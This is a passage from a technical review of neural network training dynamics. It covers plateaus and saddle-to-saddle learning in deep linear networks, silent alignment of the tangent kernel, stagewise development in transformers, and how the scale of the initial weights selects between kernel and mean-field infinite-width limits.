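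A product of many random Gaussian matrices stretches a few directions strongly and shrinks most others almost to zero, even when it preserves length on average. Modes that depend on the shrunken directions are learned later, much as they are when the initial weights are small. The gap between the two kinds of initialization was modest at around six layers and much larger in deeper networks. The size of the effect depends on the network's depth relative to its width.

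Starting the weights near the identity also avoids the plateau. In *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) trained linear networks to predict ethanol concentrations from 128 sensor features, using the fourth power of the error as the loss. When the weights started near zero, a network with $L=4$ made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and one with $L=8$ still seemed stuck after 100,000. When the weights started near the identity, both networks improved immediately and learned faster than a single matrix.

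That speedup depended partly on the loss. With squared loss, depths of 2 and 3 were slightly slower than a single matrix when each model used its best learning rate. Arora and colleagues (2018) explain that under the fourth-power loss, large errors limit the learning rate at first. As these errors shrink, the growing weights of a deep network increase its effective step size, so the smaller errors shrink faster. Under squared loss, the largest stable step does not depend on the size of the error in this way.

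A network also escapes quickly if only some of its layers start small. In the equation for one mode, if $r$ layers start at $a_0$ and the rest at 1, the small layers initially grow as $\tau\,da/dt = s\,a^{r-1}$, with $r$ replacing $L$. If two layers of a four-layer network start at 0.1 and two at 1, the network takes about $1.9\,\tau$ to half-learn a mode with $s=1$, compared with $50\,\tau$ when all four start at 0.1.

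Rawal and DeWeese proved a version of this for nonlinear networks with one output, smooth activation functions such as tanh, and the small layers placed first. The wait does not depend on the small initial scale $\varepsilon$ for $r=1$, grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$, and grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for larger $r$. The total depth affects only the constants. Their theorem requires some linear correlation between inputs and targets, and it holds because the activations stay in their nearly linear range during the escape. The result therefore supports applying the waiting time to nonlinear networks, but not necessarily the rest of the learning curve.

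### Depth after the escape

A deep network starts slowly but is not necessarily slower overall. Watanabe and colleagues studied tasks in which the input variance along direction $i$ falls as $i^{-a}$ and the target's coefficients fall as $i^{-b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Once the network leaves the origin, its loss falls as a power of the time since it left. Extra layers don't change that power on easy tasks, but each one makes the fall steeper on tasks that depend heavily on low-variance directions.

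Tasks are difficult when $p=(a+2b-1)/a$ is below 1. For these tasks, the scaling relations give a loss proportional to $t^{-pL/(1+p(L-1))}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. When $p=\tfrac12$, the decay exponent is $0.5$ for a single matrix, $0.67$ for two layers and $0.8$ for four. Bordelon and Pehlevan had earlier predicted no such benefit from adding layers, because they applied a relation from two-layer networks to every depth.

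The fall is steeper because the network's weights keep growing overall on difficult tasks, and larger weights make a deep network learn faster. This result is for gradient flow. Gradient descent with a constant learning rate could lose some of the advantage, because the growing weights also increase the sharpness, which would require smaller steps.

### How depth separates the modes

Learning in stages requires the stronger modes to finish before the weaker ones get far. Consider two modes with strengths $s_1>s_2$ that both start at $a_0$ in every layer. When the strong mode leaves the origin, the weak mode's strength per layer is roughly

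$$a_0^{\,1-s_2/s_1}\ \ (L=2),\qquad\qquad a_0\Big(1-\frac{s_2}{s_1}\Big)^{-1/(L-2)}\ \ (L>2).$$

With two layers, the weak mode also grows exponentially throughout the plateau and can nearly catch up with the strong one. With three or more layers, it grows only by a fixed factor during the plateau, however small $a_0$ is. Suppose the strong mode is 1.2 times as strong as the weak one and $a_0=0.001$. By the end of the plateau, the weak mode's layers have reached about 0.32 in the two-layer network, so $u$ is about 0.1. In the three-layer network they have reached only 0.006, so $u$ is about $2\times10^{-7}$.

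Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, turned this difference into a theorem about how small the initial weights must be. They call learning incremental if the strong mode gets close to its final value, say 90% of it, before the weak mode passes some small fraction, say 10%. Their model is the equation for one mode without the factor $L$, which affects the time scale but not the separation. For a weak mode of strength 1, the equation gives these largest initial products $u_0$ that meet the 90% and 10% levels:

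| Strong mode relative to weak mode | $L=2$ | $L=3$ | $L=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.0007 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 1.2 times | $10^{-11}$ | 0.0006 | 0.002 |

As the two strengths become more similar, the required $u_0$ shrinks exponentially in $1/(s_1/s_2-1)$ for two-layer networks, but only as a power of $s_1/s_2-1$ for deeper ones. Gissin and colleagues proved that the exponential requirement also holds for two-layer networks trained with finite steps. They conclude that incremental learning is hard to see in shallow models in practice.

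That conclusion applies best to modes of similar strength. The two-layer simulations of Saxe and colleagues showed clear stages because their modes covered a wide range of strengths and started at $10^{-6}$. Gidel and colleagues proved that the stages separate perfectly for two layers in the limit of vanishing initial weights. In that limit, between its $k$-th jump and the next, the network computes the best possible fit with only $k$ modes.

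Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that depth has the same effect outside whitened regression. For a wide class of losses, if the layers start balanced, each singular value $\sigma$ of the network's overall matrix changes at a rate proportional to $L\,\sigma^{2-2/L}$ times the component of the loss gradient along that singular direction. Extra layers therefore slow down small singular values and speed up large ones.

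They tested this on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix. The target was a random $100\times100$ matrix with only five nonzero singular values, and the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.001. When few entries were available, networks with $L=3$ and $L=4$ recovered the missing ones much more accurately than a network with $L=2$. With many entries, all three did well.

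Adding the third layer made most of the difference, as one would expect from the theorem of Gissin and colleagues. In a closer comparison, Arora and colleagues (2019) could not distinguish the results for three layers from those for four. Dividing the initial scale by 2 or 4 had no visible effect with three layers, but it moved the two-layer network towards solutions with fewer large singular values. Arora and colleagues suspect that two layers could eventually match three, but only with initial weights far smaller than practitioners normally use.

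## Learning in stages, and what happens before the loss falls

If a deep linear network starts from small enough weights, its training loss alternates between plateaus and drops. Jacot and colleagues (2021) call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because the weights appear to stay near one saddle point after another. Much of what the network later uses forms during the plateaus, so the loss curve is a poor guide to what happens in them.

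### From one saddle to the next

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. At the origin a linear network computes a matrix of rank zero, and each mode it learns raises the rank by one.

For two layers and whitened inputs, a short calculation shows that learning one mode leads to a new saddle. Suppose the network has learned the strongest mode exactly and nothing else. The remaining error is

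$$C - W_2W_1 = \sum_{\alpha\ge 2} s_\alpha\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top},$$

and gradient flow changes $W_1$ at a rate proportional to $W_2^{\top}(C-W_2W_1)$. Every column of $W_2$ points along $u_1$, which is at right angles to all the other $u_\alpha$, so this product is zero. The same argument applies to $W_2$. The weights have stopped moving although the loss is still $\tfrac12(s_2^2+s_3^2+\dots)$ and would fall if a second mode grew. In a real network the second mode is tiny but not absent, so it does grow, and the network escapes after another plateau.

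The theorem of Jacot and colleagues (2021) on the first escape requires neither whitened inputs nor a decoupled start. The network leaves the origin along a rank-one path, on which it behaves like a network with one neuron in each hidden layer. This path ends at a point where the gradient is zero. In a wide enough network, that point is another saddle unless it already minimizes the loss. The theorem therefore covers the first plateau, the first drop and the arrival at the next saddle, though for $L>3$ the result holds only with probability at least one half.

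What follows is a conjecture that the network goes on to visit saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a minimum. The proof does not extend to these later saddles for two reasons. First, random initial weights make a two- or three-layer network very unlikely to leave the origin in a bad direction, but there is no proof yet that it approaches the next saddle from a good one. Adding a little random noise to the weights near each saddle would deal with this. Second, for $L>2$, all second derivatives of the loss vanish at the origin, while at the next saddle, which has rank one, the loss curves upwards in some directions. Gidel and colleagues proved the whole sequence for two layers, but only when the inputs vary along the modes' own directions.

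If the conjecture is right, gradient flow from vanishing weights carries out a greedy search. It fits the data as well as it can with one neuron per hidden layer, then adds a second neuron to each layer and improves the fit, and continues until the fit can't be improved further. Jacot and colleagues (2021) ran this procedure explicitly and compared it with ordinary training on the task of completing a $10\times10$ matrix of rank 3. They used a network with $L=4$, a width of 100 and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. The training loss had three plateaus, which they matched to the origin and to the two saddles that the greedy procedure passed through. This result illustrates the conjecture clearly, but one small task is not enough to settle it.

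### The effect of gradient noise

The random batches of stochastic gradient descent add noise that gradient flow lacks. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that this noise neither makes a network leave a saddle early nor changes the order in which it learns the modes.

They modelled the noise as a random force whose size depends on the current weights. For a mode of strength $s$ that has reached $u$ in the network, with learning rate $\eta$, batch size $B$ and no errors in the targets, the variance that the noise adds per unit of time is

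$$\frac{2\eta}{B}\,\Big(L\,u^{2-2/L}\,(s-u)\Big)^2 .$$

The expression in the large brackets is the speed at which gradient flow would change $u$. The noise is therefore small on a plateau, where the gradient is also small, and again once the network has learned the mode. It peaks in between, at $u=0.5\,s$ for two layers and $0.6\,s$ for four, so a burst of noise along a mode is a sign that the network is about to finish learning it. If the targets contain random errors, the noise persists and $u$ keeps fluctuating around a value close to $s$.

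The derivation assumes whitened Gaussian inputs, fresh examples at every step, and modes that stay separate. In simulations without the last assumption, a linear network with $L=6$ learned five modes in descending order of strength under both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, but the stochastic version took longer. The theory predicts the order of the stages much more reliably than their timing. In one comparison, a simulation of the random-force model had learned all the modes by time 30, while real stochastic gradient descent took until about time 200.

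### Learning while the loss is flat

On a plateau, the tangent kernel can change along with the strengths of the modes. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) found in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* that the kernel can take on almost its final shape before the loss visibly falls. They call this silent alignment.

A two-layer linear network with one output, $f(x)=b^{\top}W_1x$, is enough to see the effect. Its tangent kernel is

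$$K(x,x') = x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_1x' + \|b\|^2\,x\cdot x' ,$$

where the first term comes from training the second layer and the second term from training the first. Suppose the inputs are whitened and the target is $s\,\beta\cdot x$, where $\beta$ has length 1. With random initial weights and a wide hidden layer, the kernel at first treats all input directions nearly alike. While the weights are small, $W_1$ changes only in how it handles the direction $\beta$. That part of $W_1$ grows exponentially, together with $b$, and soon dwarfs everything that $W_1$ started with. The kernel then becomes

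$$K(x,x') \approx \|b\|^2\,x^{\top}\big(\beta\beta^{\top}+I\big)x' ,$$

so it is twice as large along $\beta$ as at right angles to it. With $L$ layers it ends up $L$ times as large, because an input at right angles to $\beta$ no longer gets through the first layer, and only that layer's weights can still affect its output.

The timing can be calculated for 100 hidden neurons, initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.001, and $s=1$. Averaged over random starts, the ratio between the two directions rises from 1 to 1.58 at time $\tau$ and to 1.93 at $2\tau$. By then the loss has fallen by only about half a percent, and the network does not half-learn the target until about $5\tau$. If the initial weights were 100 times smaller, the kernel would change shape on the same schedule, but the loss would drop $4.6\,\tau$ later. The loss curve can therefore still be flat when the network has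 already learned which input direction matters.

With three or more layers, starting from smaller weights no longer makes alignment happen earlier relative to the fall in loss. Alignment requires the weights to grow by some fixed factor. In a two-layer network, the time this takes does not depend on their initial size. In a deeper network, each doubling takes a fixed share of the time before the loss falls, and with three layers the first doubling takes half. Atanasov and colleagues found that as the initial weights shrink, both times grow by the same factor, though in their three-layer simulations alignment still came before the loss had halved.

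With several modes, the kernel finishes turning before learning begins only if the weakest mode aligns well before the network learns the strongest. In the earlier example, with strengths 3 and 1 and initial strengths of 0.001, the weak mode takes about $1\,\tau$ to align and the network half-learns the strong one at $1.33\,\tau$, so the two phases overlap.

### How a changing kernel can give a kernel solution

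Once the kernel has its final shape $K_\infty$ and changes only by an overall factor $g(t)$, the output at any input $x$ follows

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -g(t)\sum_i K_\infty(x,x_i)\,e_i .$$

The factor $g(t)$ acts exactly like a learning rate that rises during training. On a clock that runs at speed $g(t)$, this is ordinary fixed-kernel training, and the loss is a sum of decaying exponentials. On the usual clock, the same training has a plateau and a sudden drop. Changing the clock does not change where training ends, so if $K_\infty$ is invertible on the training set, the final function is

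$$f(x) \approx k_\infty(x)^{\top}K_\infty^{-1}\,y ,$$

with an error that shrinks with the initial weights. Almost nothing happened to the output before the kernel took its final shape, because the kernel was so small.

This is kernel regression, as in the kernel limit, except that the kernel's shape now depends on the targets. A network can therefore learn features and still end up as a kernel method, and one could not tell from the finished network and its final kernel alone that training had left the lazy regime.

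Linear networks are a weak test of this idea because, in the cases Atanasov and colleagues analysed, regression with the final kernel gives the right answer even when the kernel keeps changing shape as the loss falls. This is not guaranteed for nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones, and measured alignment as the overlap between the kernel and the labels, $y^{\top}Ky/(\|K\|\,\|y\|^2)$. Alignment levelled off at around time 50, while the loss and the overall size of the kernel began to change only at around 300. On test images, regression with the final kernel closely reproduced the network's outputs, but regression with the initial kernel did not. A small residual convolutional network behaved similarly on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images, this time trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

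These images were all whitened, but photographs normally are not. Without whitening, the first layer has to turn twice, as in the simulation by Watanabe and colleagues. It turns first towards the correlation between inputs and targets and then, while the loss is falling, towards the true target. Atanasov and colleagues varied the amount of whitening on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a two-layer ReLU network on each version. The less the images were whitened, the longer the kernel kept changing shape and the more the trained network's outputs differed from those of regression with its final kernel. Even on unwhitened images, though, the final kernel predicted the network's outputs much better than the initial one.

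Early alignment is therefore more general than silent alignment. When the weights start small, the gradients of a ReLU or linear network change much faster than its loss whatever the data, since Chizat and colleagues' ratio $\kappa$ is of order $\sigma^{-L}$ for weights of scale $\sigma$. But whether the kernel finishes changing before the loss falls depends on the inputs.

### Stages in other architectures

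Nonlinear networks also have saddles of this kind. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain them for any layer that adds up the outputs of similar units. These units can be neurons, convolutional filters, or attention heads (the parts of a language model that combine information from different words).

Their explanation starts with the fact that a wider network can copy a narrower one. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has been trained until its gradient is zero. If we add a second neuron with the same input weights and divide the original output weight between the two, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero. Adding a neuron whose weights are all zero usually works too. Every stopping point of a narrow network therefore reappears in all wider ones, where it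 is usually a saddle because the extra neurons could improve the fit.

Gradient flow also preserves these arrangements. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and so remain identical. The weights that satisfy this condition form an invariant manifold, a set that training cannot leave, on which the network effectively has one fewer neuron. The manifold is larger in ReLU networks, where the two neurons' weights need only be proportional, and larger still in linear networks, where one neuron's weights need only be a weighted sum of the others'. In each stage of learning, the network leaves a saddle where it has $h$ effective units, stays close to the manifold for $h+1$ units, and arrives near a saddle on that manifold. Each stage adds rank in a linear network, kinks in a ReLU network, and attention heads in an attention model.

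This describes where a network could go, but not what keeps it near the manifold. Zhang and colleagues found two mechanisms that do, only one of which operates in linear networks. In linear networks, all the neurons grow fastest along the strongest mode, so they turn the same way and the weights become nearly rank one. The data determine how well the stages separate.

In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the softmax, the output depends on the square of each head's internal weights. The head with the largest initial weights then increasingly outgrows the others. The equation $dv/dt=v^2$ behaves similarly. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.083. Under $dv/dt=v$, which resembles growth in a two-layer linear network, the second would have reached 0.9 by the time the first reached 1. The separation in the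 attention model therefore comes largely from random differences between heads at the start.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations with three modes confirmed.

| Change | Two-layer linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons or heads | Hardly any effect | Shorter plateaus |
| All modes equally strong | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but still several |
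| Larger random initial weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

More heads shorten the plateaus because the largest few initial values then lie closer together.

An exponential fall in the loss does not prove that the kernel is fixed, as it is in lazy training. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large, low-rank weights with a small random perturbation. The loss fell exponentially at first and only then developed plateaus. When the initial rank was exactly what the task required, there were no plateaus, although the network still learned low-rank features.

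The results on copies and manifolds hold for deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units, and it is partly heuristic. For ReLU networks, the evidence for this movement comes from simulations. The mechanism is not universal, because it fails in tanh networks. When these networks start from small weights, they develop nearly rank-one weights, as linear networks do, because tanh is almost linear near zero. But proportional weights do not stay proportional once the units leave that nearly linear range, so nothing guides the network to the next saddle.

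### Products of inputs behave like extra layers

Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, found a more direct link between nonlinear and linear networks. They trained two-layer networks with a smooth activation function on Gaussian inputs, with targets such as $z_1$, $z_1z_2$ or $z_1+z_1z_2$, where each $z_i$ is one input coordinate rescaled to variance 1. In place of the network's many weights, they tracked one number $a_i$ for each coordinate and one number $b$ for each term. For the target $z_1z_2$, the loss in this reduced model is

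$$\tfrac12\,\big(1-c\,b\,a_1a_2\big)^2 ,$$

where $c$ depends on the activation function and on how much the two inputs vary. Apart from this constant, it is the loss of a single mode in a linear network with three layers. A target that is linear in one coordinate gives the two-layer version. The waiting times follow the same pattern as before: if the $a_i$ start at $a_0$, the wait grows as $\ln(1/a_0)$ for a linear target and as $1/a_0$ for a product of two coordinates. A two-layer nonlinear network can thus wait as long as a deeper linear one, because the target multiplies inputs together.

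For the target $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$, the reduced model predicts that the loss falls in three steps. Learning the first term enlarges $a_1$, which also appears in the other two terms, so they are then learned faster. The losses of the real networks roughly followed the predicted curves, with steps at about the right times.

Turnbull and colleagues did not derive their equations from the network's own equations, and they describe the agreement between the two as a surprise. The reduced model replaces the activation of individual neurons with one polynomial operation on the whole layer, so it cannot represent neurons that specialize and becomes less accurate on tasks where specialization matters a lot. The results so far cover simple polynomial targets, which are very different from images or text.

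### When ReLU neurons align too early

A ReLU neuron responds only to inputs on one side of a boundary, and this changes what alignment does. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, analysed it for networks with one hidden layer. While the output is still close to zero and the loss is squared error, a neuron with weights $w$ and a positive output weight turns towards the vector

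$$D(w) = \frac1n\sum_{k:\;w\cdot x_k>0} y_k\,x_k .$$

Neurons with negative output weights turn away from it. In a linear network, the sum would include all $n$ examples, so every neuron would turn along the same line. In a ReLU network, the sum includes only the examples that activate the neuron, so different neurons can settle on different directions. There are usually few such directions, and most datasets that theorists have fully analyzed have one or two.

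Boursier and Flammarion proved that, while the weights are still small, nearly all neurons either reach one of these directions or stop responding to any of the data. The proof assumes that the function guiding the neurons has no saddle points of its own. This phase lasts for a time proportional to $\ln(1/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the scale of the initial weights. The result holds when $\lambda$ is below a threshold that does not depend on the network's width. A network whose neurons share a few directions computes a simple function, which may help it predict well on new data.

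The same process can stop a network from fitting very easy data. Suppose there are three points with one input each, close to $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Two ReLU neurons can fit this V shape. But $D(w)$ gives neurons only one direction to align with, and a neuron pointing that way is active on all three points. After alignment, all the neurons with positive output weights act together as one linear function. They grow until that function is the best straight-line fit, which is nearly flat at a height of about two thirds and leaves about a third of the initial loss. Neurons with negative output weights could only make the fit worse, so training stops there permanently.

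In an experiment with similar data, the neurons had aligned after about 3,000 steps, while the network's output was still almost zero. They were growing at 6,500 steps, and after two million steps the network still computed the straight line. Boursier and Flammarion proved that this happens at any width, including in the mean-field limit. Earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks in that limit reach the lowest possible loss don't cover this example, because they assume a smooth activation function or unlimited data and it has neither.

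Small weights in ReLU networks therefore change direction before they grow, as they do in linear networks. But training a ReLU network can stall permanently after the loss drops, whereas in a wide enough linear network, every point with zero gradient is either a global minimum or a saddle from which the loss can decrease further.

### Stages that the loss does not show

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, present a different puzzle. Their average loss usually falls smoothly, yet researchers have found distinct stages underneath.

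In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for stages in the shape of the loss around the current weights. They estimated the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of nearby weights with loss within $\epsilon$ of the current loss shrinks as $\epsilon$ gets smaller. For a single weight $\theta$, the loss $\theta^2$ gives a volume proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the coefficient is $\tfrac12$. The flatter loss $\theta^4$ gives $\tfrac14$. A lower coefficient means the weights can change in more ways without affecting the loss. The researchers placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimate levelled off.

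In a language model with about 3 million parameters, this gave five stages. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which word piece tends to follow the current one. Up to step 6,500, it learned common short phrases and began to use word order. From then until step 17,000, it built an induction circuit, a pair of attention-head types that find an earlier occurrence of the current word piece and predict whatever followed it. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage. The heads that would form this circuit had already begun to exchange information during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. This resembles silent alignment, where internal structure also forms before it affects behaviour.

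The resemblance to linear networks is limited. A smaller transformer, trained to do linear regression on examples in its input, went through two long stages in which the learning coefficient fell, and many of its internal weights collapsed to zero. In saddle-to-saddle theory, the network adds complexity at every stage, so the theory does not account for a stage that removes it. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the paper, also rules out a literal saddle-to-saddle reading, because the language model's loss has no series of plateaus and its gradients never come close to zero. The post's working hypothesis is that the model may be near a critical point for part of its data but not all of it. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages in repeated runs but do not claim that the stages are universal.

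A smooth loss curve can be the sum of many sudden drops at different times, just as a linear network with many closely spaced modes can have no visible plateau after the first. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to recover such drops in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They tracked the loss on each example and split each change among selected directions in weight space. They then grouped examples whose loss changed at the same time along the same direction.

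They tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, but not the cases that require carrying a 1. In the best group, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, while splitting the loss by direction produced a group in which 97% did. About a third of the groups from the split loss had a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened out, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups often corresponded to grammatical patterns.

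Kangaslahti and colleagues used a method that favours the kind of result they found. They kept only directions along which the loss fell on average, and for each direction they dropped the examples whose loss rose, which removed nearly half of them in the addition task. They also chose the directions in which the loss curves most, though many other choices were possible. The experiments make a good case that a smooth average can hide sudden learning in small transformers, but they do not show whether slow growth near a saddle causes the sudden learning, as it does in a linear network, or whether something else does.

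## How initialization scale selects the infinite-width limit

The four-premise argument counts against the kernel limit, which is only one way to make a network infinitely wide. If the initial weights shrink somewhat faster with width than in the kernel limit, the features keep changing during training even at infinite width, and plateaus can persist.

### Between a minimum and a saddle

Jacot and colleagues (2021) worked out the effect of this choice for deep linear networks. They gave every weight the initial variance $\sigma^2 = w^{-\gamma}$, so a larger $\gamma$ means smaller weights. The exponent has to be at least $1-1/L$, because otherwise the initial output would grow without limit as the network gets wider. They then calculated how far the starting point lies from the nearest global minimum, $d_{\min}$, and from the nearest saddle, $d_{\text{sad}}$. Both are ordinary distances in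 the space of all the weights. For convex losses that the zero matrix does not minimize, their Theorem 1 gives, up to constant factors,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\gamma<1:&\quad d_{\min}\sim w^{-(1-\gamma)(L-1)/2}, & d_{\text{sad}}&\sim w^{(1-\gamma)/2},\\
\gamma=1:&\quad d_{\min}\sim 1, & d_{\text{sad}}&\sim 1,\\
\gamma>1:&\quad d_{\min}\sim 1, & d_{\text{sad}}&\sim w^{-(\gamma-1)/2}.
\end{aligned}
$$

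Short calculations give the same powers. Setting the first and last matrices to zero is enough to reach a saddle. The network's output is then zero, and so is its gradient, because the gradient for every layer contains at least one of these two matrices. The much larger matrices between hidden layers do not have to change. The number of weights in the first and last matrices is proportional to $w$, so the distance to this saddle is about $\sqrt w\,\sigma = w^{(1-\gamma)/2}$.

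The distance to a minimum is roughly the change the output needs divided by the slope of the output with respect to the weights. The squared slope is the tangent kernel, which is about $L\,w^{(1-\gamma)(L-1)}$ at initialization. For $\gamma<1$, the slope grows with the width, so a very wide network can fit the data by moving its weights only slightly. For $\gamma>1$, the slope shrinks to zero as the width grows, but the nearest minimum stays within a constant distance. This is because changing a few weights per layer by order-one amounts creates a narrow network that fits the data, and the other weights are too small to disturb it much.

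The table shows the sizes for $L=4$ and a width of 1,000, leaving out the constant factors.

| Distance to the nearest | $\gamma=\tfrac34$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | 0.075 | 1 | 1 |
| Saddle | 2.4 | 1 | 0.03 |

The smallest allowed exponent, here $\tfrac34$, gives the kernel limit apart from a change of learning rate. Jacot and colleagues cite a result by Greg Yang and Edward Hu that the kernel also stays fixed for every $\gamma$ between $\tfrac34$ and 1. The kernel limit therefore covers a range of scalings that ends at $\gamma=1$.

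The theorem describes only where training starts, but the training runs of Jacot and colleagues at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000 show the same division. In the kernel regime, the loss of their wide networks decayed exponentially, while at $\gamma>1$ the plateaus lengthened with width. At $\gamma=1$, even the wide networks approached a saddle at the start of training, but the plateau was as long at a width of 1,000 as at 100. In every regime, the differences between the ten random starts at each width shrank as the networks got wider, so the plateaus at $\gamma=1$ are not due to a few unlucky starts.

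### A plateau at infinite width

For two layers and whitened inputs, one equation reproduces all three behaviours. As before, let $\mathbf a$ be the weights from a mode's input direction to the hidden neurons and $\mathbf b$ the weights from the hidden neurons to its output direction, and let $u=\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b$ be the mode's strength in the network. In a very wide network, both vectors start with squared length $c = w\sigma^2$, and they are almost perpendicular both to each other and to the vectors of every other mode. The modes therefore do not compete. Training stretches $\mathbf a+\mathbf b$ by the same factor by which it shrinks $\mathbf a-\mathbf b$, so the product of their lengths stays constant. It follows that

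$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2\sqrt{c^2+u^2}\;(s-u).$$

The width now enters only through $c = w^{1-\gamma}$. If $\gamma<1$, $c$ grows with the width, the square root hardly changes, and $u$ approaches $s$ exponentially. If $\gamma>1$, $c$ goes to zero and the equation becomes the logistic equation, in which $u$ stays small for a long time and then rises suddenly. If $\gamma=1$, $c$ stays constant, and the equation keeps its nonlinear form however wide the network is.

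The table gives half-learning times from this equation, in units of $\tau$, for a mode with $s=1$. The third column uses weights ten times smaller than the second, so $\sigma^2 = 0.01/w$.

| Width | $\gamma=\tfrac12$ | $\gamma=1$, $c=1$ | $\gamma=1$, $c=0.01$ | $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.33 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.33 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0035 | 0.33 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

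The scaling $\gamma=1$ allows a plateau but does not guarantee one. According to the equation, the loss falls faster at some point only if $c$ is below about $0.2\,s$. With $c=1$, a two-layer network therefore shows a plateau followed by a drop only for modes with strength $s$ above about 5. An infinitely wide network at $\gamma=1$ can train almost exactly like a lazy one if its initial weights are large compared with the task.

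Jacot and colleagues point out that when $\gamma>1$, training makes no progress in the infinite-width limit over any fixed number of steps, because the starting point moves closer to the saddle as the width grows. A theory of this regime has to rescale time so that each unit covers more steps at larger widths. With two layers, the length of the plateau increases with the logarithm of the width. With more layers, it should increase roughly as $w^{(\gamma-1)(L-2)/2}$, so for $L=4$ and $\gamma=2$, ten times the width would mean a plateau about ten times as long.

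### How features keep moving

The special role of $\gamma=1$ also shows in the sizes of individual weights and features. For one hidden layer, this scaling amounts to dividing the sum over neurons by $w$ instead of $\sqrt w$. The output is then an average over neurons, so it depends only on the distribution of their output and input weight pairs, $(a_j,u_j)$. This distribution becomes smooth as the width grows. Each neuron's weights change in response to the errors, which depend on the whole distribution. The mean-field limit takes its name from physics, where a mean-field theory describes each particle as responding to the average effect of all the others.

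Extending this to deeper networks took longer because the matrices between hidden layers are large and random, and their randomness does not average out simply. Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterization (µP) sets each layer's initial variance and learning rate so that every layer's features change by an amount of order one. *Infinite-width limit of deep linear neural networks* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) gives the scales for a network with three weight matrices. The first matrix has initial variance 1, the middle one $1/w$ and the last one $1/w^2$, with learning rates in the proportions $w : 1 : 1/w$. Dividing the first matrix by $\sqrt w$ and multiplying the last by $\sqrt w$ leaves the output unchanged, and makes all three variances $1/w$ and all three learning rates equal. For linear networks, µP and Jacot and colleagues' case $\gamma=1$ are therefore the same scaling written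 in two ways.

The next table compares the orders of magnitude in a network whose features start at order one.

| Quantity | Kernel limit | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Initial output | $1$ | $1/\sqrt w$ |
| Change in the output | $1$ | $1$ |
| Change in one feature | $1/\sqrt w$ | $1$ |
| Change in one middle-layer weight, from an initial $1/\sqrt w$ | $1/w^{3/2}$ | $1/w$ |

The size of individual weight changes is a poor test of whether a network is learning features. With 10,000 neurons per layer, a typical weight in the middle matrix starts at 0.01, and in µP it changes by about 0.0001, or one percent. This resembles lazy training, and Chizat and colleagues (2022) remark that it may seem counter-intuitive, but the changes are coordinated. In a network with one output, each gradient step adds a rank-one matrix to the middle layer. When this matrix acts on the features from the layer below, 10,000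 terms of size 0.0001 with the same sign add up to a change of about 1. The initial weights are a hundred times larger, but their contributions have random signs, so they also add up to only about 1.

In µP, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight of about $1/w$, so the output starts near zero. To reach the targets, the features or the last layer's weights must change by as much as their own initial size. Simon and colleagues describe this as the key step in finding a limit with feature learning.

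Chizat and colleagues (2022) proved that, under this scaling, training the three-matrix linear network approaches gradient descent on a specific infinitely wide linear network with no randomness as $w$ grows. In the limiting network, a fixed matrix of zeros and ones replaces the random middle matrix. This works because multiplying a random vector by a large random matrix produces a new random vector unrelated to the earlier ones, and multiplying that by the transpose returns the original plus another new random vector. The fixed matrix records which vector leads to which. After $k$ steps with $d$ input dimensions, only about the first $dk$ rows of the limiting network's weights are nonzero, so a computer can simulate an infinitely wide network exactly for a limited number of steps.

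For any fixed number of steps, the finite network approaches this limit at a rate close to $1/\sqrt w$, where $w$ is the width. In simulations with ten input dimensions, the path of the overall linear map converged to the limiting path as the width increased.

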